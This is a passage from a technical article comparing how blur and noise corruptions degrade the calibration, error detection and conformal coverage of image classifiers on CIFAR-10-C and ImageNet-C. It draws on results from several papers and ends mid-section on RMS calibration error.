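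Ensembles also had better Brier scores, with a median on CIFAR-10 of 0.299 against 0.425 for plain softmax. These scores are not divided by the number of classes, although the paper's formula includes that division. With ten classes, a divided score could not exceed 0.2. Versions of dropout and variational inference that treat only the last layer as uncertain need less computation, but their median ECE on CIFAR-10 was slightly worse than the plain network's.

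An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training, storage and computing time as a single network, so Ovadia and colleagues tested different sizes. They found that five networks gave most of the gain, though adding more, up to 50, still helped a little. The plots behind this result show only Gaussian blur, so they don't establish that five networks are enough under noise.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean images falls short

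Temperature scaling works well on images like those used to fit it. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), one fitted temperature cut the ECE of a wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.022 to 0.009. But in the 2019 comparison, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.180 or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets.

In the table's image results, temperature scaling beats plain softmax at every quartile, but it helps much less on corrupted images than its results on clean images would suggest. The stronger warning in the blog post, that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data", does not hold for these images. It was true of the study's advertising-click data, where the median ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

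*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the hidden assumption that probabilities calibrated for one kind of image will also suit another. Suppose, for example, that 74 per cent of the clean images with the earlier scores of 4, 1 and 0 are classified correctly, so that *T* = 2 is right. If noise produces the same scores on images of which only 54 per cent are classified correctly, the right temperature for those images is about 4, but no one could work that out from the clean images.

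Their remedy is to fit temperatures on deliberately damaged images as well as clean ones. They took 5,000 labelled images, made five increasingly pixelated copies of the set, and fitted a temperature to each of the six sets. For a new batch of unlabelled images, they compute the network's average confidence, find which of the six sets has the closest average, and use its temperature. Averaged over the other corruption types, this gave a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on clean images alone, most clearly at high severity.

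The method assumes that two batches with the same average confidence have the same accuracy, even if one is pixelated and the other noisy. If the model were more confident on noisy images than on pixelated ones at equal accuracy, the method would choose too low a temperature for the noisy images. Salvador and colleagues tried other corruptions in place of pixelation and found little difference in overall performance, which is some evidence that the assumption is reasonable. However, that result is also an average over corruption types, so it could hide a failure on noise.

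### What the pooled box plots hide

Each box in the 2019 plots summarises 16 numbers, one for each corruption type at a given severity. The box marks the quartiles and the whiskers mark the smallest and largest values. Noise, blur, fog and the other types share one box, so the plots don't show which type produced the largest ECE. A method that is very well calibrated on every blur and poorly calibrated on every noise could have much the same box as a method with the opposite pattern.

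Pooling corruption types is still common. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) merges 15 corruption types into a single test set per severity, and *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only by severity.

Gaussian blur is the only corruption that Ovadia and colleagues plot separately, so there are no matching plots for noise. One plot shows the number of predictions above each confidence level at severity 3. Others show the Brier score and its components as blur increases. The calibration component varies much less than the total score, so most of the change in the score comes from predictions that carry less information, not from miscalibration.

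The paper therefore contains no separate ECE figures for blur and noise. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to build large ensembles with less computation, by sampling extra networks from the region of good weight settings around each trained one, and compares it with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10-C. Its appendix has a separate ECE curve for each of 18 corruptions, including defocus blur, motion blur, shot noise and impulse noise, but doesn't print the exact values.

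Gaussian noise is missing from those 18. A figure in the main paper may show it, but the figure is labeled Gaussian noise in the text and Gaussian blur in the caption. The appendix covers Gaussian blur, which suggests that the text is right. The figure plots accuracy and log-likelihood, not ECE, so it provides little evidence about calibration either way.

### Allowing for chance and for disagreement between networks

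Small differences in ECE can arise by chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. With 10,000 images in ten equal bins and an accuracy of about 0.7 in each, such a model would get an ECE of about 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the median ECE was 0.034 for dropout and 0.037 for the ensemble, a difference smaller than 0.01.

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, objects to Ovadia and colleagues' use of ECE for a different reason, which would hold even with unlimited test data. Gopal argues that an ensemble can be read as a claim that one of its networks is right but nobody knows which. Its averaged prediction then mixes the right network's prediction with those of the wrong ones, so some calibration error is to be expected even if the claim is true. Gopal's paper also has separate results for blur and noise.

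Gopal's example uses a single number *y* instead of images. In the model, *y* is normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean, which has its own distribution centred on 0 with variance 1. Averaged over the possible means, the prediction for *y* is a normal distribution around 0 with variance 2, so half of the values should fall below 0. If the true mean is 0.5, only 31 per cent do. More test data does not remove this calibration error, even though the true mean is well within the range that was likely under the model.

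Gopal's alternative is a posterior predictive check, which compares the real ECE with the values that the ensemble itself would lead one to expect. It works like this:

1. Pick one network from the ensemble at random and treat it as the truth.
2. Use its probabilities to draw an invented label for every test image.
3. Compute the ECE of the whole ensemble's averaged predictions against these labels.
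4. Repeat many times and record the share of the simulated ECEs that are below the real one.

A share of 0.5 means the real ECE is typical of the simulations, and a share of 1 means it is larger than all of them. Gopal counts the check as passed unless the share is exactly 0 or 1.

### Blur and noise separated

Gopal ran this check on the CIFAR-10 networks from the 2019 study, with 50 networks in the ensemble, and tested each of 19 corruption types separately. Gopal first fitted a temperature for each network on a fifth of the clean test images, then left the corrupted versions of those images out of the test. The table gives the share of the ensemble's simulated ECEs that were below its real ECE, rounded to two decimals.

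| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Glass blur | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shot noise | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Impulse noise | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

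The ensemble's calibration error stays within the expected range up to severity 4 for defocus blur, but only at severity 1 for Gaussian noise, where it is barely within the range. Each of the 50 networks supplies about 2 per cent of the simulations, so a share of 0.98 means that such a large error would be unsurprising under roughly one of the networks.

At both severity 2 and severity 3, the ensemble passes 15 of the 19 checks and fails the same four: Gaussian noise, shot noise, speckle noise and glass blur. Three of these are pixel noise, and glass blur also shuffles nearby pixels. Among the noises, the ensemble passes only impulse noise at these severities, and it still passes at severity 4. Monte Carlo dropout does better on these checks overall, but its only failure at severity 2 is on Gaussian noise.

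Some of this difference could come from the strength of the corruptions. Defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C is very mild at the lower severities, so comparing it with Gaussian noise is unfair. Motion blur is a better comparison, since Zhang and colleagues found that it does almost the same pixel damage as Gaussian noise at severity 2. At that severity, the ensemble passes on motion blur, with a share of 0.70, but fails on Gaussian noise. Its real accuracy on the noisy images was lower than in every simulation, so it was overconfident on them. This is the best evidence from the 2019 networks that noise harms calibration more than blur that does similar pixel damage.

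An ensemble can pass the check and still have confidence that isn't safe to use. The more the networks disagree, the wider the range of simulated ECEs, and the easier the check is to pass. If an ensemble has an ECE of 0.15, its confidence is wrong by 15 percentage points on average, whether or not the networks' disagreement indicated this. Gopal accepts that low calibration error is still worth aiming for, but the check shows only whether an ensemble accounted for enough of its own uncertainty.

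Gopal's plots also show the real ECE, although without printed values. For the ensemble, it climbs to roughly 0.5 at the highest severities of Gaussian noise, while the scale for defocus blur ends at about 0.2. Noise might have produced the larger ECE only because it caused more mistakes. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.5 can be right on at most half of the images, whereas under defocus blur the ensemble was right on more than half at every severity.

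Researchers could compare Gaussian noise and defocus blur at equal accuracy without training new networks, because Ovadia and colleagues released their models' predictions. According to the code repository, *uq benchmark 2019*, the files are separated by method and corrupted CIFAR-10 set, with predictions from five independently trained models. Researchers can use these files to plot ECE against accuracy for each corruption and check whether the gap between the two curves is larger than the differences between training runs.

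## Blur and noise compared in newer image classifiers

Since Gopal's work, studies that separate blur from noise have mostly reported measures other than ECE. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a detector can identify a network's wrong answers on CIFAR-10-C. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) measures coverage on ImageNet-C. Coverage is the share of images whose correct label appears in a short list made using the model's probabilities.

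The table puts these results beside Gopal's. For error detection and coverage, higher is better.

| Measure | Model and test set | Severity | Blur | Noise | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10-C | 5 | 0.66 (Gaussian) | less than 0.66 (all types) | Blur |
| Accuracy lost | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10-C | 5 | less than 0.72 (all types) | 0.72 (impulse) | Noise |
| ECE | 2019 ensemble, CIFAR-10-C | 5 | at most about 0.2 (defocus) | about 0.5 (Gaussian) | Noise |
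| Error-detection AUROC | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10-C | 5 | 0.70 (defocus) | 0.70 (Gaussian) | Level |
| Error-detection AUROC | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10-C | 5 | 0.75 (defocus) | 0.60 (Gaussian) | Noise |
| Coverage | ImageNet-C | 3 | 0.50 (defocus) | 0.51 (Gaussian) | Level |
| Coverage | ImageNet-C | 5 | 0.23 (defocus) | 0.10 (Gaussian) | Noise |

Noise is worse in four rows and blur in one. This suggests that noise is worse overall, but the evidence is weaker than the count implies because blur and noise at the same severity level are not equally strong. The only row with a direct measure of calibration also covers the oldest networks, so the evidence for newer ones is indirect.

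### Spotting wrong answers on CIFAR-10-C

Dadalto and colleagues took two standard network designs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34, trained them on CIFAR-10, and tested them on 19 corruptions at severity 5. They compared two detectors. The older one, Doctor, gives each image the score

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class *k*. The score is near 0 when one label has almost all the probability. If two labels have 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, and if they have 0.5 each it is 0.5. High scores mark answers that are likely to be wrong.

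Their own detector, Rel-U, also looks at which labels share the probability:

$$\sum_j \sum_k d_{jk}\, p_j\, p_k$$

The weight $d_{jk}$ is large for pairs of labels that tend to share probability when the network is wrong, such as cat and dog, which it often confuses. If every pair of different labels had weight 1, Rel-U would give the same score as Doctor. Dadalto and colleagues tuned both detectors only on clean images before testing them on corrupted ones.

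| Corruption, severity 5 | DenseNet-121, Doctor | DenseNet-121, Rel-U | ResNet-34, Doctor | ResNet-34, Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Zoom blur | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Glass blur | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
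| Shot noise | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Impulse noise | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

These are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ResNet-34, each detector scores lower under all four kinds of noise than under any of the five kinds of blur. If a user sets Doctor's threshold to accept 95 per cent of the network's right answers, Doctor also accepts 60 per cent of the wrong ones under defocus blur and 85 per cent under Gaussian noise.

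DenseNet-121 does not show this ranking. Its worst result is on Gaussian blur, its second worst is on impulse noise, and defocus blur ties with Gaussian noise. Both networks were tested on the same corrupted files, so a mismatch in severity can't explain why their results differ. The network matters too, perhaps because of its design or because of luck in training. The ten repetitions behind each figure vary the images used for tuning and testing but not the trained network, so the small spreads that Dadalto and colleagues report, mostly 0.01 or less for Doctor, don't show whether a second ResNet-34 would have the same gap.

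Doctor's performance partly follows the classifier's accuracy. Gaussian blur lowers DenseNet-121's accuracy more than any other corruption, and Doctor also does worst on that network under Gaussian blur. But on ResNet-34, impulse noise lowers accuracy the most, while Doctor does slightly worse under Gaussian noise.

On ResNet-34, replacing the Doctor detector with Rel-U raises the AUROC under defocus blur from 0.75 to 0.82 but leaves it at 0.60 under Gaussian noise. So when this network misclassifies a blurred image, its probabilities still look somewhat like those of its mistakes on clean images, and a detector trained on clean mistakes can use that similarity. Under Gaussian noise, either the similarity is absent or Rel-U can't detect it.

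These results do not measure calibration error, which can fall sharply without a detector getting better at rejecting wrong answers. Dadalto and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs, which cut its ECE from 0.41 to 0.03. At the same 95 per cent setting, the share of wrong answers that the Doctor detector accepted fell from 76 to 55 per cent, while the share that the Rel-U detector accepted went from 52 to 53 per cent.

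### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels in place of a single answer, and promises that the set will contain the right label a chosen share of the time, say 90 per cent. The common version, split conformal prediction, goes like this:

1. Take *n* labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each a score, equal to 1 minus the network's probability for the correct label.
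3. Sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 images this is the 90th. It becomes the threshold.
4. For a new image, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For example, if the threshold is 0.95, the set contains every label that the network gives a probability of at least 0.05. An easy image may get one label, while an ambiguous image may get four or five.

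The guarantee depends on a condition called exchangeability, which Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*. The labelled images and the new one must be equally likely to have come in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor network gives longer lists. The 90 per cent is an average over images, and the rate may be much lower for some kinds of image.

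If the labelled images are clean and the new one is noisy, the condition fails and 90 per cent coverage is no longer guaranteed. The network will probably give the new image's correct label less probability than usual, so the image's score is likely to rank high.

### Coverage by corruption type

Octadion and colleagues mainly study rare classes. Their method uses the weights of the network's last layer to predict a separate threshold for a class that has no labelled examples to spare. As a stress test, they also set thresholds on clean ImageNet images and applied them to all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severities 3 and 5, where they state that no guarantee holds. On clean images, an ordinary threshold aimed at 90 per cent coverage achieved 0.901.

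They also report how often the set is empty, which happens when even the network's most probable label falls below the required probability. An empty set at least warns the user that the network has no reliable answer. A set that contains only wrong labels is harmful because it gives no such warning. Every image gets an empty set, a set with the right label or a set with only wrong labels, so the frequency of the last follows from the printed figures. The "misleading" columns give the share of non-empty sets that lack the right label.

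| Corruption | Coverage, severity 3 | Empty | Misleading | Coverage, severity 5 | Empty | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.500 | 0.268 | 0.32 | 0.229 | 0.497 | 0.54 |
| Motion blur | 0.512 | 0.236 | 0.33 | 0.220 | 0.425 | 0.62 |
| Zoom blur | 0.528 | 0.190 | 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.272 | 0.50 |
| Glass blur | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.59 | 0.141 | 0.500 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.509 | 0.201 | 0.36 | 0.096 | 0.545 | 0.79 |
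| Shot noise | 0.470 | 0.213 | 0.40 | 0.113 | 0.492 | 0.78 |
| Impulse noise | 0.502 | 0.188 | 0.38 | 0.113 | 0.523 | 0.76 |

Coverage falls sharply under both blur and noise. At severity 3, it is roughly half for every type except glass blur, where it is far lower. At severity 5, it falls to about 0.1 for the three noise types and stays above that for all four blur types.

At severity 3, defocus blur, motion blur and Gaussian noise have almost the same coverage, between 0.500 and 0.512, so they can be compared more directly than severity settings usually allow. The network left the set empty on 27 per cent of the defocused images but only 20 per cent of the noisy ones. It gave a misleading set on 23 per cent of all defocused images, 25 per cent of all motion-blurred images and 29 per cent of all noisy images. At similar coverage, then, the network's confidence was more likely to stay above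 the threshold under noise, as one would expect if noise inflates confidence in a way that blur does not.

This evidence is only modest. Coverage does not measure accuracy, the comparison uses a single cut-off on the probabilities, and the results are averages over three random splits, with no spread given for these columns. Zoom blur also has a misleading share close to that of Gaussian noise. Still, at both severities, defocus, motion and zoom blur have lower misleading shares than any of the three noises. Glass blur behaves unlike the other blurs, as it did in Gopal's checks.

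Severe loss of contrast reduced coverage to 0.053, even lower than under Gaussian noise at severity 5. But 76 per cent of the prediction sets were empty, and only 19 per cent of images got a misleading set, compared with 36 per cent under Gaussian noise. A user who treats an empty set as a warning is safer with the low-contrast images than with the noisy ones, despite the lower coverage.

Some implementations return the top label instead of an empty set. Chau and colleagues do this in their own construction, and note that it preserves coverage but removes the warning an empty set gives. On badly corrupted images, preserving coverage this way doesn't justify losing the warning, because most of the added labels will probably be wrong.

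Giving classes their own thresholds doesn't repair the damage. The method of Octadion and colleagues raised coverage of the worst-served class by 0.058 on clean images, but by only 0.003 over all the corrupted conditions. Other repairs need information that someone with a noisy camera may not have. Giving more weight to labelled images that resemble the new ones requires an estimate of how the mix of images has changed, and adjusting the threshold over time requires the correct labels for recent images.

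### More mistakes do not mean worse calibration

Many papers report accuracy for each corruption, but accuracy alone can't show how blur and noise compare in their effect on calibration, because it doesn't include the model's confidence. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) makes the same point about confusion matrices, which count how often images of each class receive each label. Temperature scaling never changes the chosen label, so it leaves the matrix unchanged. A network that makes its mistakes with confidence 0.99 can have the same matrix as one that makes them with confidence 0.40.

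They tested whether people and neural networks mistake one category for another more often than the reverse, using photographs from 16 categories under 12 kinds of distortion, including uniform pixel noise. People's errors were slightly lopsided for many pairs of categories. The networks' errors were strongly lopsided for fewer pairs, with images from several categories assigned to the same few labels. Among the lopsided pairs, the average difference between the two directions was 0.141 for networks and 0.042 for people. These results don't show how well calibrated the networks are, because a network could assign noisy images to one of those labels with either high or low confidence.

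In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) report results in which accuracy and calibration do not always go together. They tested five networks on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and averaged the results over the corruption types. Swin-B and the two ViT models are transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The last two columns concern methods of correcting the confidence, including SMART, which the paper introduces.

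| Network | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.138 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.21 | 0.126 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Swin-B | 0.41 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.41 | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.38 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are equally accurate, but Swin-B's uncorrected ECE is nearly 50% higher. ViT-B/32 is less accurate than both and has the lowest ECE of the five classifiers. Results on clean photographs would not have predicted this ranking, because there the order of the three transformers is reversed and ViT-B/32 has the highest ECE.

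The first row also shows roughly how far confidence falls. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so ResNet-50's average confidence on these images is at most 0.33. On clean images, its accuracy is 0.76 and its ECE is 0.037, so its average confidence is at least 0.72. Its confidence therefore drops by more than half, though not quite as far as its accuracy.

Medical images show the same looseness across many more models. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared 15 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use. They trained simple classifiers on these numbers for skin lesions, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, then damaged the test images in five ways at three strengths. The types of damage included Gaussian blur and Rician noise, the kind found in magnetic resonance scans.

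Across 43 pairings of encoder and data set, the loss of calibration caused by the damage had a correlation of 0.63 with the loss of discrimination. Discrimination here is the chance that a random image with a given diagnosis gets a higher score for that diagnosis than a random image without it, so it concerns the diagnosis and not error detection. A straight-line prediction from the loss of discrimination would account for about 40 per cent (0.63 squared) of the variation in the loss of calibration.

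On skin lesions, the encoders MedGemma and MedSigLIP still discriminated well on damaged images, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On retinal photographs, the ECE of LLaVA-Med rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst condition. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038. Lin and colleagues pool five kinds of damage in these figures, so the figures don't show whether blur or noise did more harm. Accuracy is not a reliable guide to this either, because calibration can worsen even when a model still discriminates well.

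### A separate temperature for each image

SMART sets a separate temperature for each image, instead of using one for all images as ordinary temperature scaling does. A small network with 49 adjustable values computes the temperature from the image's margin, the gap between its two highest scores. Accuracy again stays the same.

The margin is a sensible thing to use because it narrows down which temperatures can produce a given confidence. Suppose the target confidence is *p*, above one half, and there are *K* classes. With *m* for the margin and *S* = 1/*p* − 1, the temperature must satisfy

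$$\frac{m}{\ln\bigl((K-1)/S\bigr)} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{m}{\ln(1/S)}$$

In the earlier example of three classes with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the margin is 3. From this margin, the temperature needed to lower the confidence to 0.8 must be between 1.44 and 2.16, and the exact value is about 1.65. The highest score alone would not narrow the range, because the other scores could be anywhere below it. With only two classes, the two bounds are equal, so the margin determines the temperature exactly.

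Guo, Tao and colleagues also changed the objective used for fitting. They found that the usual objective, maximising the probability of the correct labels, can worsen calibration. When they fitted their margin network this way for ViT-B/32, the loss kept falling through all 80 rounds, but ECE began to rise after round 30 and ended 8 per cent higher than it had been then. SMART instead minimises a smoothed version of ECE, which results in a very low ECE in every row of the table above.

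The methods were fitted on 20 per cent of the validation images and tested on the rest. Temperature scaling cut ResNet-50's ECE on corrupted images from 0.138 to 0.020, whereas a temperature fitted on clean images helped far less in the 2019 comparison. The fitting images for ImageNet-C were therefore probably corrupted too. If so, the table's results apply to someone who already has labelled examples of the corruption, which is an easier case than a user whose camera has just started to produce noisy pictures.

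The paper also charts how much each method reduced ECE for each corruption type. For ViT-B/16, temperature scaling made calibration worse on eight types: shot noise, speckle noise, snow, brightness, pixelation, JPEG compression, saturation and spatter. None of these is a blur, but six are not noise either, and Gaussian noise is not among them, so the list gives little support to the idea that noise is a special problem. The list also reflects changes in ECE, so it doesn't rank the corruptions by calibration error. A type whose ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.04 would be on it, but one whose ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.10 would not, even though its calibration was worse both before and after scaling.

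SMART improved calibration on every type in the ViT-B/16 charts. However, it gives any two images with the same margin the same temperature, however they were corrupted, and this limitation matters for blur and noise in particular. Suppose that at a certain margin a network is right on 80 per cent of blurred images and 60 per cent of noisy ones. A map fitted on an equal mixture of the two would tend to give a confidence of about 0.70. The ECE at that margin, measured on the mixture, would be zero, but the network would be underconfident by 0.10 on the blurred images and overconfident by 0.10 on the noisy ones.

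## Adding noise one frequency at a time

The comparisons so far suggest that noise often harms calibration more than blur, but they don't explain why. The best-known explanation is that ordinary networks rely partly on fine detail, or high spatial frequencies, and noise fills an image with fine detail unrelated to the object in it. Yin and colleagues tested this idea by adding one wave at a time to clean images and recording which waves caused mistakes. They measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results explain calibration only when combined with other evidence.

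### How a Fourier heat map works

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network is wrong when its test images contain one added wave, for every possible wave. To make one for CIFAR-10:

1. Choose a frequency and a direction, and draw that wave as a 32 by 32 pattern. Scale the pattern so that its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a fixed strength, which was 4 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. Add it to each colour channel or subtract it, choosing at random.
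3. Do this to 1,000 test images and record the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Colour one square of a grid to show that error rate. Repeat with the other waves until the grid is full, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

In symbols, the altered image is

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is the wave of length 1, *v* is the strength, and *r* is +1 or −1 at random.

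Every wave in the map has the same L2 norm, so differences in error come from frequency and direction, not from the size of the change. A norm of 4 spread over 1,024 pixels changes the typical pixel by 4/√1024, or 0.125. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C changes it by 0.10.

A network trained in the ordinary way, with only random flips and crops, had a high error rate with noise at all but the lowest frequencies. So did a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76 per cent of clean photographs, but some waves that changed the typical pixel by only 0.07 cut its accuracy to below 30 per cent. Some waves that changed it by 0.11 cut accuracy to below 10 per cent, although a person could still recognise the pictures.

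Fine detail contains information about the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures containing only high frequencies. These pictures looked almost blank to people, yet the networks classified more than half of them correctly. Other networks got more than 30 per cent right from the low frequencies alone, when the pictures were little more than blobs of colour. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of information, including fine patterns that people can't see.

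The heat map shows the effect of putting the whole change into a single wave, while Gaussian noise of a similar length divides it among about a thousand very weak waves. Because networks are not linear, adding up the squares of the map doesn't give the combined damage from many weak waves, so the map doesn't directly predict the effect of pixel noise.

### Noise of equal length in different frequency bands

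A second experiment spreads the change over many waves but still keeps its length constant. Yin and colleagues drew Gaussian noise for each CIFAR-10 image, filtered it to leave only a band of low or high frequencies, and rescaled the result to a length of 8 in each colour channel. This changes the typical pixel by 0.25 before clipping, far more than any noise in CIFAR-10-C.

The ordinary network was compared with two others, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially, which means altering each training image slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error. With noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, which contains only waves that fit at most once across the picture, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. With noise in the high-frequency bands, it did much worse than both.

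The change in the networks' ranking is good evidence that frequency itself matters. The noise had the same length in every band, so a difference in strength can't explain it.

### Why blur also counts as high-frequency

To apply the idea to real corruptions, Yin and colleagues calculated how much of each corruption's change lies in high frequencies. If *X* is the clean image and *C*(*X*) the corrupted one, the high-frequency share is

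$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X) - X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X) - X\rVert^2}$$

where *H* is a filter that removes low frequencies and the double bars stand for length. On CIFAR-10, the filter keeps waves that repeat at least three times across the picture both horizontally and vertically. That is 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 components, so white noise has a share of about 0.71. (A quirk of this filter is that fine stripes running exactly up and down count as low-frequency, because they don't vary vertically at all.)

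The formula measures the change that blur makes, and a light blur mostly changes the fine detail of a photograph. Its share is therefore not low, even though the blurred picture has less fine detail. The three-pixel average described earlier changes a wave that repeats every 32 pixels by about 1 per cent. It changes one-pixel stripes by 133 per cent, because it reverses them and reduces them to a third of their strength. Among slow waves, doubling the frequency multiplies the power of this fractional change by 16. The power of the wave itself in a typical photograph falls to a quarter, so the power of the change still grows fourfold.

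Once a blur has erased the fine waves, widening it further changes almost only the coarser waves, which are much stronger in photographs. The high-frequency share of the change it makes to the image therefore falls as the blur widens. Yin and colleagues averaged over all five severities, which hides this trend.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) calculated the same share for ImageNet-C with a circular filter. They too class both noise and blur as high-frequency corruptions.

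The high-frequency share can't show whether a corruption added detail or removed it, because squaring the change discards its sign. Suppose a picture contains one fine wave. Erasing the wave and doubling its strength are changes of the same size at the same frequency, so they have the same share, but erasing it leaves a blank picture and doubling it leaves a picture with twice the contrast. If blur and noise affect calibration differently, their high-frequency shares will not explain the difference.

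### Training on noise as a test of the explanation

If networks fail on noisy images because they depend on fine detail, training them on noise should make them depend less on that detail. They should then do better on corruptions that change fine detail and worse on those that change broad shading, such as fog and loss of contrast. Yin and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, at a level chosen at random between 0 and 0.1 for each training step. They gave another network only the low frequencies of each image, using a filter in both training and testing. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

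| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Shot noise | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Impulse noise | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Glass blur | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Zoom blur | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Defocus blur | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Motion blur | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Fog | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
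| Contrast | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The effects of noise training match the prediction for noise, fog and contrast, but the results for blur are mixed. Accuracy rose by 24 points on glass blur and 6 on Gaussian blur, barely changed on zoom and defocus blur, and fell by 4 points on motion blur. On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.70 on Gaussian noise but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on defocus blur.

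The last column shows the opposite pattern. A network that never receives fine detail is nearly as accurate on most blurred images as on clean ones, but it gains much less on noise. This is probably because white noise affects every frequency, including the coarse part of an image, which light blur leaves mostly unchanged. The filter lets through 15 × 15 of the 32 × 32 frequency components, and with them 22 per cent of the noise's power.

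A model can become more robust to noise without losing accuracy on fog and contrast. Saikia and colleagues list error scores, scaled so that AlexNet gets 100, for a ResNet-50 trained on speckle noise. Its score on Gaussian noise is 51, compared with 80 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its scores on fog and contrast are practically unchanged. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations tuned only for accuracy on clean images. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 0.77 to 0.86 and improved results on noise, fog and contrast.

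### Fog, the counterexample

If only frequency mattered, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog, which is a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise" by giving the wave at each frequency a random strength whose typical size matched the effect of real fog at that frequency. They trained a network on images with this noise added and tested it on the fog images in CIFAR-10-C.

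The network's heat map showed that the training had made it more robust to individual low-frequency waves, as intended. But its accuracy on the corruption with the same spectrum fell at every severity, from 0.961 to 0.909 at the mildest and from 0.743 to 0.463 at the most severe.

Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to filter out because natural images have most of their content there. Another likely reason is that fog fades the picture, so its effect depends on the picture, whereas fog noise is independent of it. An experiment by Saikia and colleagues fits the second reason. They trained a network further on images with altered contrast, also a low-frequency change, and its accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness without falling on clean images.

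The same contrast training improved accuracy on some kinds of noise and reduced it on blur, although both are high-frequency corruptions by the formula above. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) ask in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* whether robustness to a set of waves reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those waves, and the fog result shows that it sometimes doesn't.

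### What these training methods did to calibration

Later studies of training methods also measured calibration. Several use the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root:

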